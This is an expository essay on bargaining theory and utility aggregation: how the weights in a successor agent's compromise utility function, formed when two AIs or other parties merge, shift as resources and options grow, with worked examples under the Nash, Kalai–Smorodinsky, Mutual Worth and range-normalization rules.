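# How the weights in a merged agent's utility function behave as resources and options grow

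## Why a weight means nothing without a scale

Two agents with different goals can cooperate by merging, which means they build a successor agent, hand it their resources and give it a goal that combines theirs. In the simplest version, the successor maximizes a compromise utility function, which multiplies each party's utility by a weight and adds the results. The proposal comes from discussions of advanced AI, but it uses mathematics from welfare economics, where economists have argued since the 1950s about how to add up the preferences of different people.

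The parties choose the weights with certain resources and options in mind. If resources later multiply, or new technology makes unforeseen outcomes possible, the same weights may produce a very different split. Judging whether the balance has shifted, and towards whom, requires knowing what a weight measures.

### The merger proposal

Wei Dai (2008) gave an early statement of the idea in *trade or merge?*, posted in July 2008 to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. The post considers two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and contract enforcement, and they miss opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but take on agency costs, the losses that arise when the people who run a firm pursue their own interests. Dai thought two AIs could largely avoid both kinds of costs by creating a third AI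 that optimizes a weighted average of their utility functions, and transferring all their information and physical assets to it. Each original AI would have to verify the new AI's goal only once, during construction. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a single agent.

Vladimir Slepnev and others took up the idea in later forum discussions, and Dai returned to it in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*. The proposal assumes that each agent has a utility function the other can inspect, which is far from certain for systems built on neural networks. If the assumption holds, building the successor together deals with enforcement, since neither party can cheat afterwards. The parties must still bargain over which of the many Pareto optimal outcomes to choose, meaning those where nobody can improve one party's position without worsening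 the other's. In a weighted sum, the weights determine which of these outcomes is chosen.

One suggestion is to set the weights by strength. The wiki entry *value handshakes* quotes an essay by Scott Alexander about two AIs, one that wants paperclips and one that wants thumbtacks. They can avoid a ruinous war by merging into a successor that shares the values of both. The entry puts these values in proportion to each AI's strength or chance of victory. But a ratio of 60 to 40 has no definite meaning until somebody fixes how much paperclip utility and how much thumbtack utility count as one unit.

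### Utility and its units

The utility functions here are von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) utilities. A VNM utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. An agent has such a function if its preferences satisfy four axioms: it can compare any two lotteries; its comparisons are transitive; mixing the same third lottery into both sides of a comparison never reverses it; and a small enough chance of any outcome, however good or bad, can be outweighed.

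*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) builds a utility scale from preferences over fruit. Suppose a person likes bananas best, coconuts least and strawberries somewhere in between. Give the banana the number 1 and the coconut 0. The utility of a strawberry is then the probability s at which the person is indifferent between a strawberry for certain and a lottery that yields a banana with probability s and a coconut otherwise. The 1 and the 0 don't measure how intensely the person wants a banana. If we gave the two fruits different numbers, keeping the banana's higher, each utility u would become a × u + b, with a positive, and every choice between lotteries would stay the same. The constant b moves the zero and the factor a changes the unit.

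The same construction works for outcomes that become available later. Suppose grapes arrive, and the person is indifferent between a banana and a 25% chance of grapes with a coconut otherwise. On the old scale, grapes then have utility 1/0.25 = 4. Rescaling so that grapes have utility 1 lowers the banana to 0.25 and the strawberry to a quarter of its old number. Both scales describe the same preferences, but a weight that two parties agreed on for the first scale has only a quarter of the effect on the second.

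The effect of a weight depends on the units of the utility it multiplies. Suppose a merged agent must choose between project P, which gives the first party utility 4 and the second party utility 1, and project Q, which gives them 2 and 6.

| Units and weights | Total for P | Total for Q | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 4 | Q |
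| First party's utility times 10, its weight divided by 10 | 0.05 × 40 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 | 0.05 × 20 + 0.5 × 6 = 4 | Q |
| First party's utility times 10, weights unchanged | 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 1 = 20.5 | 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 6 = 13 | P |

The second row changes only the notation. In the third row the weights are still "equal", but the decision is reversed. Adding a constant to either utility raises both totals by the same amount, so where each utility's zero is set doesn't affect the choice, although it affects some rules people use to set weights.

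### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing weights

The usual justification for a weighted sum, rather than a product or some other formula, is the economist John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), Harsanyi had in mind a moral observer who ranks states of society. In a merger, the successor takes the observer's place. The theorem assumes that each party's preferences over lotteries satisfy the VNM axioms, that the successor's do too, and that the successor respects unanimity. Respecting unanimity means that if every party considers one lottery at least as good as another, so does the successor, and if at least one party also strictly prefers it, the successor strictly prefers it too. Some weighted sum of the parties' utilities, plus a constant, then represents the successor's preferences.

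Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof that needs little more than coin flips. Put each party's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1. Write W(a, b) for the successor's utility when the first party gets a and the second gets b, and set W(0, 0) = 0. Now compare two lotteries. In one, heads brings (a, b) and tails brings (0, 0). In the other, heads brings (a, 0) and tails brings (0, b). Each party has the same even chance of the same result either way, so both are indifferent, and the successor must be indifferent as well. Therefore

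W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b).

The first party is also indifferent between a for certain and its best outcome with probability a, so W(a, 0) = a × W(1, 0). The same reasoning applies to the second party, and

W(a, b) = a × W(1, 0) + b × W(0, 1).

The weights, W(1, 0) and W(0, 1), are the values that the successor places on giving one party its best outcome and the other its worst. The three assumptions don't determine how large either weight should be, and both weights are defined by a "best outcome" that may change. The proof also treats every combination of results for the two parties as possible, but scarce resources rule out some of them. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that some proofs avoid this step, but the algebra is harder and the weights may not be unique.

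d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, list what the original result leaves open. If the successor only has to be indifferent whenever all parties are, a weight can be zero or even negative; the stronger unanimity condition above makes all of them positive. Several sets of weights may fit the same preferences, unless for every party there is a pair of lotteries about which that party alone is not indifferent. The gap that matters most for a merger is that the theorem supplies no weights independently of the utility functions that go into the sum. d'Aspremont and Mongin do obtain equal weights, by adding an axiom of anonymity: swapping the utility numbers between the parties leaves the ranking unchanged. This helps only once the numbers are on a common footing. For an agent that counts paperclips and one that counts thumbtacks, somebody still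 has to choose the units before a swap means anything.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk observe that one can always build the weights into the units, so that an unweighted sum represents the same preferences. Greaves goes further in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, arguing that a sum of VNM utilities across individuals is not well defined when the utilities come from separate rankings, because separate rankings contain no standard for comparing one individual's unit with another's. In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) defend Harsanyi's utilitarian reading of his theorem but concede that their argument does not establish equal weights. According to the forum post *Gains from trade*, researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford had trouble choosing weights when they looked for a single way to resolve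 negotiations or merge moral theories. A weighted sum seemed clearly correct to them, but every way of weighting had problems.

Some mergers also have no fixed weights that both parties would accept. Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, described two AIs, one that gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips and one that gets 1 unit if at least 60% becomes staples. Each gets nothing otherwise. A successor that maximizes the sum pursues whichever goal has the better chance, even if the difference is tiny, so the AI with the other goal refuses to merge. Unequal weights only change which AI refuses. The parties can solve this by drawing the weights at random before the merger, which gives each a roughly even chance of a successor that pursues its goal.

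In Dai's other case, two AIs with different beliefs find a safe with a combination lock. An attempt costs $1, which is worth 2 units to each of them elsewhere, and the contents are worth 3 units. Each is 90% sure of its own guess, but the guesses differ. Acting separately, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units, more than the 2 it gives up, so it tries. A successor with the average of their beliefs gives each guess a probability of 0.45, expects 1.35 units from an attempt and leaves the safe shut. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) contains a general version of this objection and a theorem that extends Harsanyi's formula to parties with different beliefs. The extended formula reduces to the plain weighted sum when the beliefs agree.

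### A running example

The simplest case in which growth matters has two parties with the same beliefs and one resource. Party L has resource-linear utility, which rises in proportion to the resources devoted to it, without limit. Party B has bounded utility, which cannot exceed a fixed ceiling however much it receives. If the successor devotes x to L and y to B,

U_L = x, U_B = 1 − e^(−y), and x + y = R.

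B's utility can't exceed 1. The first unit of resources adds 0.632, the second adds 0.233, and the tenth adds less than 0.0001. The merger happens at R = 2, and resources later grow to R = 200. Only the relative size of the two weights affects what the successor does, so a single number, the weight ratio, describes the compromise. It is B's weight divided by L's, with both utilities in the units just given.

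The feasible set contains every combination of utilities that the parties could jointly bring about, including by lottery. At R = 2 its outer edge, written with L's utility first, runs from (2, 0) through (1, 0.632) to (0, 0.865). The edge bulges outwards because B's returns diminish, so a lottery between two divisions never beats a direct division, and Dai's problem with the 60% goals does not arise. The ideal point gives each party the most it could get if the successor ignored the other. At R = 2 it is (2, 0.865), which no division reaches.

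The disagreement point is the utility each party would get without a merger. The utility functions alone do not determine it. If the alternative is a war that destroys everything, the point is (0, 0). If each party would keep one unit of resources, it is (1, 0.632).

At R = 200 the ideal point is effectively (200, 1). L's best outcome is now 100 times as good as before in L's own units, while B's is about 16% better. Bargaining rules and normalization methods set their scales using points like these, so they can give quite different weights before and after the growth.

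### Four meanings of balance

"The balance has shifted towards L" can mean four things. None of them depends on the units of utility, so they are safer to rely on than the weights.

As an arbitrary example, suppose each party receives 1 unit at R = 2, and the successor gives 190 units to L and 10 to B at R = 200. B's share of resources falls from 50% to 5%, but the fraction of its own maximum utility that it attains, measured from the utility of receiving nothing, rises from 73% to over 99.99%. L's fraction also rises, from 50% to 95%. B therefore loses heavily as measured by its share of resources, even though it ends up with practically all it could want.

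B's share of each additional unit can also differ from its share of the total. B received 9 of the 198 new units, or about 4.5%, but the successor may not have handed them out evenly. It may have given B its 9 units first and every later unit to L. In that case B's share of the next unit is zero, even though B still holds 5% of the total. An agent deciding whether to support further growth will care more about the next unit than about the total.

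Finally, one party's attitude to risk can decide which gambles the successor takes. Risk tolerance is minus the first derivative of a utility function divided by its second. It equals 1 for B at every level of resources and is infinite for L. Its reciprocal is the Arrow–Pratt measure of absolute risk aversion, which, as d'Aspremont and Mongin point out, stays the same under any change of the utility function's zero and unit. Suppose that a coin flip adds 2 units of resources or removes 1. Starting from 1 unit, L accepts because its expected utility rises from 1 to 1.5, while B refuses because its expected utility would fall from 0.632 to 0.475. If the successor holds both units, one for each party, and faces the same flip, it can leave B's unit alone and let L bear the whole gain or loss. L's expected utility then rises and B's stays the same, so the successor accepts at any positive weights,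 as L would, even though half of the resources are B's.

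## How bargaining rules turn the available outcomes into weights

Harsanyi's theorem leaves the weights open, but a bargaining rule determines them. The rule uses the feasible set and the disagreement point to select one outcome, and the weights follow from that outcome.

### Reading weights off an outcome

Suppose the parties agree on an efficient outcome, meaning a point on the outer edge of the feasible set. Because the set includes lotteries, it has no dents: every point on the straight line between two feasible points is feasible too. It is therefore possible to draw a straight line through the agreed point that leaves the whole feasible set on one side. All points on this line have the same value of

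w_L × U_L + w_B × U_B

for some pair of weights, and no feasible point has a higher value. A successor with these weights can do no better than the agreed outcome. Diffractor, in *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, a post by a pseudonymous forum author, describes this as a way to reverse-engineer how much each party matters from the outcome alone.

In the running example, moving a little resource from L to B lowers L's utility by 1 per unit moved and raises B's by e^(−y) per unit, where y is the amount B already has. The successor leaves B with y units only if the weighted loss equals the weighted gain, so w_L = w_B × e^(−y), and the ratio w_B / w_L is e^y. This ratio is 2.72 for an equal split of 2 units and about 22,000 for the earlier split of 190 units to L and 10 to B.

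At a corner of the edge, a range of weights makes the same outcome optimal. Along a straight stretch, one ratio makes every point equally good, so the successor can't choose between them from the weights alone. If both parties had linear utility and the same scale, a ratio of 0.99 would give L everything, while a ratio of exactly 1 would leave all divisions tied, and the parties would have to specify the division as well as the weights.

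In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) studies agents that cannot communicate but whose decisions are correlated. The paper shows that the weights are unique, up to a common factor, wherever the edge of the set of available outcomes is smooth. Treutlein recommends choosing the outcome first and then deriving the weights, because weights chosen in advance can leave a party worse off than no deal.

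### The Nash solution

The mathematician John Nash proposed the best-known rule in 1950. Among the feasible outcomes that leave neither party below its disagreement utility, the Nash solution is the one with the largest product of gains,

(U_L − d_L) × (U_B − d_B),

where d_L and d_B are the utilities at the disagreement point. Doubling one party's utility numbers doubles every product and leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged, so the parties need no common unit.

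The weights follow from a short calculation. Let g_L and g_B be the gains at the solution, and consider a small feasible change that adds a to L's utility and b to B's. The product changes by approximately a × g_B + b × g_L. Dividing by g_L × g_B turns this into

a/g_L + b/g_B,

which cannot be positive, because the product is already at its maximum. The same holds for large changes, since a lottery with a small chance of a large change amounts to a small change in the same direction. The Nash solution therefore maximizes U_L/g_L + U_B/g_B. Each party's weight is one divided by its gain over disagreement, and the weight ratio is L's gain divided by B's.

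A commenter on Armstrong's post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* argued that only one outcome is consistent with weights of this kind, even though the weights and the outcome depend on each other. If there were two consistent outcomes, each would do at least as well as the other under its own weights. Adding these two comparisons shows that the sum, over the parties, of each party's change in utility times its change in weight is at least zero. But a party's Nash weight falls whenever that party's gain rises, so every term in the sum is zero or negative. All the terms must therefore be zero, and the two outcomes are the same. The commenter had originally tried weights based on each party's distance from its best outcome, but the argument fails for those because a party's weight rises as it does better.

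With disagreement at (0, 0), the Nash product in the running example is (R − y) × (1 − e^(−y)). Setting its derivative to zero gives

e^y + y = R + 1.

At R = 2 the solution is y = 0.79, so L receives 1.21, and the ratio of B's weight to L's is e^0.79, or about 2.21. At R = 200 the solution is y = 5.28 and the ratio is about 196. The ratio has risen almost ninetyfold, while B's share of the resources has fallen from 40% to 2.6%. Both changes occur because L's gain has grown from 1.21 to 194.7, while B's has grown only from 0.55 to 0.995. B's higher weight only partly compensates for how little further resources affect B's utility.

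The asymmetric Nash solution raises each agent's gain to a power before multiplying the gains together. The powers represent bargaining strength, and each agent's weight becomes its power divided by its gain. Changing the units of utility doesn't affect the powers, so a proposal that two AIs divide influence 60 to 40 has a definite meaning. If L has a power of 0.6 and B has 0.4, B receives 0.64 units at R = 2 and 4.88 at R = 200.

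### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced one of Nash's assumptions and obtained a different rule. Their solution depends on the ideal point. It is the efficient outcome at which every party obtains the same fraction of its largest possible gain over disagreement. With disagreement at (0, 0), the condition in the running example is

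(R − y)/R = (1 − e^(−y))/(1 − e^(−R)).

The results are close to Nash at R = 2 and differ more at R = 200.

| | Nash, R = 2 | Kalai–Smorodinsky, R = 2 | Nash, R = 200 | Kalai–Smorodinsky, R = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's resources | 0.79 | 0.76 | 5.28 | 3.93 |
| B's share of resources | 40% | 38% | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| Fraction of maximum utility, L | 60% | 62% | 97.4% | 98.0% |
| Fraction of maximum utility, B | 63% | 62% | 99.5% | 98.0% |
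| Weight ratio | 2.21 | 2.15 | 196 | 51 |

The two weight ratios at R = 200 differ by a factor of almost four, but the allocations differ by only 1.35 units out of 200. Since the ratio is e^y in this example, small differences in what B receives produce large differences in the ratio.

Treutlein doubts that equal fractions are fair, and gives an example in which three parties, two of them with the same goal, must divide one unit of surplus. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives half the surplus to the shared goal and half to the third party, whereas the Nash solution gives two-thirds to the shared goal. Treutlein also considers the Nash solution easier for independent agents to converge on, because it has simpler axioms for many parties and more support from models of how bargaining proceeds.

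### Can better options make a party worse off?

In the running example, both parties gain from growth under either rule. Differentiating the Nash condition shows that B receives a fraction 1/(1 + e^y) of each new unit and L receives the rest. B's fraction is 31% at R = 2 and 0.5% at R = 200.

For the Nash solution, this holds whenever there is one divisible resource, neither party has increasing returns, and growth leaves the disagreement utilities unchanged. At an interior solution, marginal utility divided by gain must be the same for both parties. This quotient falls as a party receives more. If growth left one party with less, its quotient would rise, so the other party would also have to receive less, which is impossible because the total has grown.

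New technology can do more harm, because it can change the shape of the feasible set. Suppose disagreement gives both parties 0 and the efficient edge runs in straight lines from (0, 1) through (0.75, 0.75) to (1, 0). The Nash solution is (0.75, 0.75). A new technology then makes (1, 0.7) possible, so the edge runs from (0, 1) to (1, 0.7) and down to (1, 0). Every old outcome remains feasible, and for any level of the first party's utility between 0 and 1, the second party could now have more than before. But the Nash solution moves to (1, 0.7), and the second party loses 0.05. Its weight rises from 1.33 to 1.43, so a party can gain weight while losing utility.

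The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution avoids this particular result. Both parties' ideal utilities are 1 before and after the feasible set grows, so the rule gives them equal utilities, which rise from 0.75 to 0.77. In general, the solution satisfies individual monotonicity, which means that if the feasible set grows and only one party's ideal utility rises, that party does not lose. If neither ideal utility changes, neither party loses.

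Adopting this rule means giving up another property of the Nash solution, independence of irrelevant alternatives. The Nash solution does not change when options are removed, as long as the chosen outcome and the disagreement point remain. In *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions*, Rachmilevitch calls a rule "standard" if it treats the parties symmetrically, ignores the units of utility and never selects an outcome on which everyone could improve. Nash is the only standard rule with independence, and Kalai–Smorodinsky is the only one with individual monotonicity. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) characterizes a family of rules with Nash at one extreme. These rules calculate a separate set of weights for each outcome, much as an arbitrator might consult several inequality-averse experts and adopt the highest of their valuations.

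Individual monotonicity also doesn't protect a party when only the *other* party's ideal improves. *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (Kalai, 1977) proposes rules that protect both parties in this case. The parties fix the proportions in which they will gain, for example one to one, and then move as far from the disagreement point in those proportions as the feasible set allows. If the feasible set grows and the disagreement point stays the same, they can go at least as far as before, so nobody loses.

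An economy with two goods shows how the three rules differ. Party M needs one unit of energy and one unit of minerals for each unit of utility. Party E gets one unit of utility from each unit of energy and has no use for minerals. There are 3 units of energy, and if the parties fail to agree, both get nothing.

| Utilities of M and E | 1 unit of minerals | 2 units of minerals | 3 units of minerals |
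|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 1 and 2 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.75 and 2.25 | 1.2 and 1.8 | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| Proportional, equal gains | 1 and 1 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 1.5 and 1.5 |

The second unit of minerals makes energy more useful to M, and E is worse off under both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. The third unit changes only the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. M uses no more than 1.5 units of minerals in any of these outcomes, but the third unit raises the most that M could obtain, so E must give up more energy for both to receive the same fraction of their maximum possible gains.

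Under equal gains, E never loses. But with only 1 unit of minerals, the successor leaves a unit of energy unused, because M can't use it and giving it to E would make the gains unequal. The weights that fit this outcome put zero on E. If the successor gave E the spare energy anyway, E would have 2 units at first and lose half a unit when more minerals arrived.

Proportional solutions also require the parties to compare their utilities. In the running example, equal gains in the original utility units give B 1.28 of the 2 units of resources. At R = 200, they give B about 199 units and L only about 1, because L may not gain more utility than B, and B's utility cannot exceed 1. The weight ratio is then about 10^86. Allowing L to gain 100 units of utility for each unit B gains would raise L's limit to 100 units of resources, but any fixed proportion sets some limit. Near that limit, L would receive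 almost nothing from further growth, and B would receive resources that are practically worthless to it.

This makes proportional rules a poor fit for a merger between these two parties. Monotonicity is still desirable, because a party that expects to lose from a larger feasible set has a reason to keep the set small. *Monotonic solutions to general cooperative games* (Kalai and Samet, 1985) generalizes proportional rules to egalitarian ones for larger groups and shows that, given some other weak axioms, these are the only monotonic rules. It also shows that if each party maximizes its own utility and controls how far it cooperates, monotonicity is necessary and sufficient for full cooperation.

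### The Mutual Worth solution

Stuart Armstrong proposed a rule that sets the weights directly. His example in *Gains from trade* is a slug that may own one leaf and a republic that controls a galaxy. If their utilities were scaled to give their interests equal standing, a large part of the galaxy's production would go to the slug, and the republic would refuse. Armstrong wanted the weights to reflect power, which he measured by what each party would gain from controlling the other's decisions.

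The Mutual Worth solution rescales each party's utility to 0 at the default, which serves as the disagreement point, and 1 at its "utopia" point, where that party controls both parties' decisions. The successor maximizes the sum of the rescaled utilities, so a party's weight is one divided by the difference between its utopia and default utilities. The rule multiplies the republic's utility by a huge factor because the republic would gain at most a leaf from controlling the slug, and it divides the slug's utility by a huge factor because the slug would gain a galaxy. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution uses the same scale but equalizes the rescaled gains instead of adding them.

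Dai objected in the comments that the rule can heavily favour a party with diminishing returns. For example, Alice and Bob might each own 1 unit of a resource, which they keep if they make no deal. Alice's utility equals the amount she receives. Bob's utility also equals his amount up to 1 unit, then rises at one-ninth of that rate until it reaches 1.1 at 1.9 units, and stays flat after that. Controlling both units would raise Alice's utility by 1 and Bob's by only 0.1, so the rule multiplies Bob's utility by 10. While Bob has between 1 and 1.9 units, giving him more adds 10/9 per unit to his rescaled utility, whereas Alice's utility changes by only 1 per unit. Bob therefore ends up with 1.9 units and Alice with 0.1, compared with the 1 unit she would have kept without a deal.

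The same thing happens in the running example if each party would keep half of the resources without a merger. At R = 2, B receives 1.46 units and L's holding falls from 1 to 0.54. At R = 200, B receives 104.6 and L's holding falls from 100 to 95.4. L's loss is a much smaller share of its holding at R = 200, but the extra 4.6 units are worth almost nothing to B.

In Dai's other example, Alice and Carol both have linear utility and Alice owns slightly more. Controlling Alice's resources is worth slightly more to Carol than controlling Carol's is to Alice, so Alice gets the higher weight and receives everything. If Carol had owned slightly more, she would have received everything. One reply described a worse case, in which Alice owns 1.1 units, Carol owns 1, and somebody offers Alice a deal that would add 1 unit to her holding and 1.2 to Carol's. If Alice refuses, she ends up with all 2.1 units.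 If she accepts, Carol owns 2.2 units to Alice's 2.1, and Alice ends up with nothing. Alice therefore refuses an offer that would have increased both their holdings. The reply suggested setting the default before the offer, since Carol would also value controlling Alice's decision to accept or refuse it.

Armstrong accepted the calculation for Bob but disputed the explanation. Bob benefits because his utopia point is only slightly better than his default, and diminishing returns are just one way this can happen. If Alice's utility jumped to 2 once she had 1.05 units, she would receive 1.05 and Bob 0.95. The richer party can also lose. In another of Armstrong's examples, Alice has $1,000 and Bob has $1,100. Alice's rescaled utility is −1 at nothing, 0 at her default and 1 at the full $2,100, while Bob's is −0.5, 0 and 1 at the corresponding points. Giving everything to Alice yields a total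 of 0.5, while the default and giving everything to Bob each yield 0, so Alice gets everything.

Armstrong observed that Alice and Carol's linear utilities make the efficient edge a straight line, and that maximizing a sum almost always picks one end of it. He thought an agent should accept this, because its utility function already includes its attitude to risk. Straight stretches would also be short in realistic cases, where returns diminish. Dai preferred rules such as Nash, which tend to select a point in the middle. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* shows that when the parties can compensate each other freely and the edge is flat, both Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky maximize the surplus and split it equally. Alice and Carol have no surplus to split, so under these rules they would keep what they own.

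Armstrong's main defence of Mutual Worth concerns an agent that doesn't know whom it will meet. If Kalai–Smorodinsky gives both parties a rescaled gain of h in some situation, and Mutual Worth gives them x and y, then x + y is at least 2h, because Mutual Worth maximizes the sum. An agent that is equally likely to be on either side expects (x + y)/2, which is at least h. It may lose from a particular deal, but on its own scale the loss is never larger than the most it could have gained.

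The weak point is the assumption of symmetry. Dai described an Alice who is equally likely to meet Carol, who owns slightly more than Alice, or Dave, who owns almost nothing. Alice risks losing everything for the chance of a small gain. Armstrong replied that he had assumed complete ignorance about the other party, and conceded that this Alice would prefer Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky. Others pointed out that most agents have some idea how they compare with their trading partners, and that a unit of rescaled utility is worth different amounts in different situations. They also noted that the rule rewards agents for caring little about whatever they don't control, which gives them a reason to change their preferences.

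Parties can restrict Mutual Worth to outcomes that leave neither worse off than the default, but this gives up part of the advantage Armstrong claimed. Treutlein rejects the unrestricted rule because it does not guarantee that everyone gains. Treutlein also sees no special merit in maximizing a sum, since the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky outcomes maximize weighted sums too, with different weights.

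### The disagreement point and the option set

The Nash solution depends heavily on what would happen without a merger. At R = 200, with a disagreement point of (0, 0), B receives 5.28 units and the weight ratio is 196. If each party would instead keep the single unit it held before growth, B receives 6.27 units and the ratio is 527. If each would keep 100 units, the disagreement point lies on the efficient edge, so the Nash solution leaves B with 100 units and the ratio is e^100, or about 3 × 10^43. Choosing among these figures requires judging whether the growth would have happened without the merger and who would have received it.

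In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) examine this dependence in another setting. The parties are the moral theories a person considers possible, and each theory's probability is its power in the asymmetric Nash solution. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that a party that stands to gain little from agreement has a stronger position, which can outweigh a large difference in power. Suppose that a theory with 99% probability assigns 1 to option A and 0 to option B, while a theory with 1% probability does the reverse. If disagreement is worth −1,000 to the 99% theory and 0 to the 1% theory, the formula selects option B. Disagreement is so much worse than either option for the 99% theory that the difference between A and B hardly affects the size of its gain from agreement.

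Moral theories don't literally negotiate, so no fact determines the outcome if they disagree. For that outcome, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider the worst available utility for each theory, a lottery over which theory determines the choice, weighted by each theory's probability, or an outside baseline such as doing nothing. Two companies or two AIs would usually have a real alternative to merging, but they might still dispute what it is.

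The set of options enters through the same door. In one of their examples, a grant-maker is unsure whether animals count morally and has four applications. The numbers give the value of each if all sentient animals count and if only humans do:

- cash transfers to poor communities: 10 and 10
- leaflets promoting veganism: 20 and 0
- eradicating a disease that mostly affects humans: 15 and 9
- painful migraine research on rats: −50 and 0

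Nobody would fund the rat research, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think including it as an option should not affect the choice. Whether it does depends on the disagreement point. If this point is set at each theory's worst value among the efficient options, it is (10, 0), and with equal probabilities the Nash solution selects disease eradication, with a product of 5 × 9 = 45. If it is set at each theory's worst value among *all* options, it is (−50, 0). Cash transfers then have a product of 60 × 10 = 600, disease eradication has 65 × 9 = 585, and the grant-maker chooses cash transfers. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt recommend a disagreement point that ignores inefficient options. They regard full independence of irrelevant alternatives as more debatable, because a party may reasonably aspire to more when its best available outcome improves.

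The Nash solution also depends on how many choices the parties bargain over at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a person who must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to spend a budget on preventing human extinction or on helping homeless people. The person gives equal probability to two moral theories. One slightly favours killing the one and greatly favours preventing extinction. The other greatly favours letting the two die and slightly favours helping the homeless. If the theories bargain over each choice separately, the Nash solution is a coin flip for each choice, and each theory's expected utility is 0. If they bargain over both choices together, the solution follows each theory on the choice where its preference is stronger, and each gets a utility of 9 out of a possible 10. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this dependence as a defect, because nobody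 can model every decision as part of one bargain. Parties to a merger therefore have a reason to settle as many future choices as they can foresee in a single agreement.

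## Range normalization

Range normalization rescales each party's utility so that its worst feasible outcome is 0 and its best is 1, and the successor maximizes the sum. Unlike a bargaining rule, it doesn't require the parties to agree on what each would get without a merger. In the original units, a party's weight is one divided by its range, the difference between its highest and lowest feasible utility. The weight ratio is therefore L's range divided by B's. Economists call this normalization the zero-one rule and the resulting way of ranking outcomes relative utilitarianism.

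### What the rule gives each party

In the running example, L's utility ranges from 0 to R and B's from 0 to 1 − e^(−R). The successor gives B resources until e^y equals the weight ratio, so

y = ln(R / (1 − e^(−R))).

| | R = 2 | R = 200 | R = 200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight ratio | 2.31 | 200 | 200 billion |
| B's resources | 0.84 | 5.30 | 26.0 |
| B's share of resources | 42% | 2.6% | about 1 part in 8 billion |
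| Fraction of maximum utility, L | 58% | 97.4% | over 99.99% |
| Fraction of maximum utility, B | 66% | 99.5% | over 99.99% |

Once R is above about 5, B's range and the weight ratio are practically 1 and R, respectively. Each unit that B receives cuts the value of its next unit by a factor of 2.72, so the ratio must grow by that factor for B to receive one more unit. Doubling the resources doubles the ratio but adds only 0.69 units to B's allotment.

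The logarithm comes from how quickly B's utility approaches its ceiling. If B's utility were y/(1 + y), which approaches 1 more slowly, B would receive √(R + 1) − 1 units, or 13.2 at R = 200. B's share of the total would still shrink towards zero as R grows.

At R = 200 the result is almost the same as the Nash solution with disagreement at (0, 0), which gives B 5.28 units. Nash weights divide each party's utility by the gain it receives, while range weights divide it by the largest gain it could receive. These two gains are almost equal when both parties get nearly everything they could want.

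Range normalization takes no account of what the parties own. If each would keep 1 unit at R = 2 without a merger, B's utility would be 0.632, but the range-weighted successor gives it only 0.568. If each would keep 100 units at R = 200, the merger lowers B's utility from almost 1 to 0.995 and raises L's from 100 to 194.7. B's loss is small in the second case, but B would still do better by refusing to merge. The parties could rule out such losses in advance, as they could under Mutual Worth.

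### Arguments over the zero-one scale

The economist Amartya Sen doubted in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that the zero-one rule was especially fair, because other scales are just as symmetrical. For example, each person's worst option could be given 0 and the utilities of all the options made to add up to 1. Suppose there are three options, and the first party likes one while the second likes two equally. The zero-one rule makes each liked option worth 1 to the party that likes it, but Sen's alternative makes the second party's two options worth only ½ each, which halves that party's weight. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord point out in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that with a fixed number of options, Sen's alternative amounts to scaling by the difference between the average utility and the worst option's utility.

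The philosopher Daniel Hausman, by contrast, argued in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995) that the zero-one rule is the only way to compare the strength of different people's preferences, and that it is unfair. He held that a conception of well-being is untenable if it permits no ethically acceptable comparison, and concluded that well-being can't consist in the satisfaction of preferences. In a 1996 reply with the same title, Ruth Weintraub rejected his arguments for the first step. She added that the requirement of acceptable comparisons, if correct, would also undermine other plausible conceptions of the good.

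Much of this dispute is about whether the rule measures something real. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord separate that question from two others. One is whether a scale is a fair way to limit the influence of someone with extreme preferences, even if those preferences really are stronger. The other is whether it can serve as a convention for reaching an equitable agreement when no fact settles how the utilities compare. An AI that counts paperclips and one that counts thumbtacks need only a convention, but each still has reason to ask how it would fare under a proposed one.

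Ted Lockhart applied the idea to moral theories in *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000). A person who is unsure which theory is right weights each theory's verdict by the probability that the theory is right, and therefore needs a common scale. Lockhart's Principle of Equity among Moral Theories treats the highest degree of rightness available in a situation as equal across theories, and does the same for the lowest. The principle applies to each situation separately, so the scale changes from one decision to the next.

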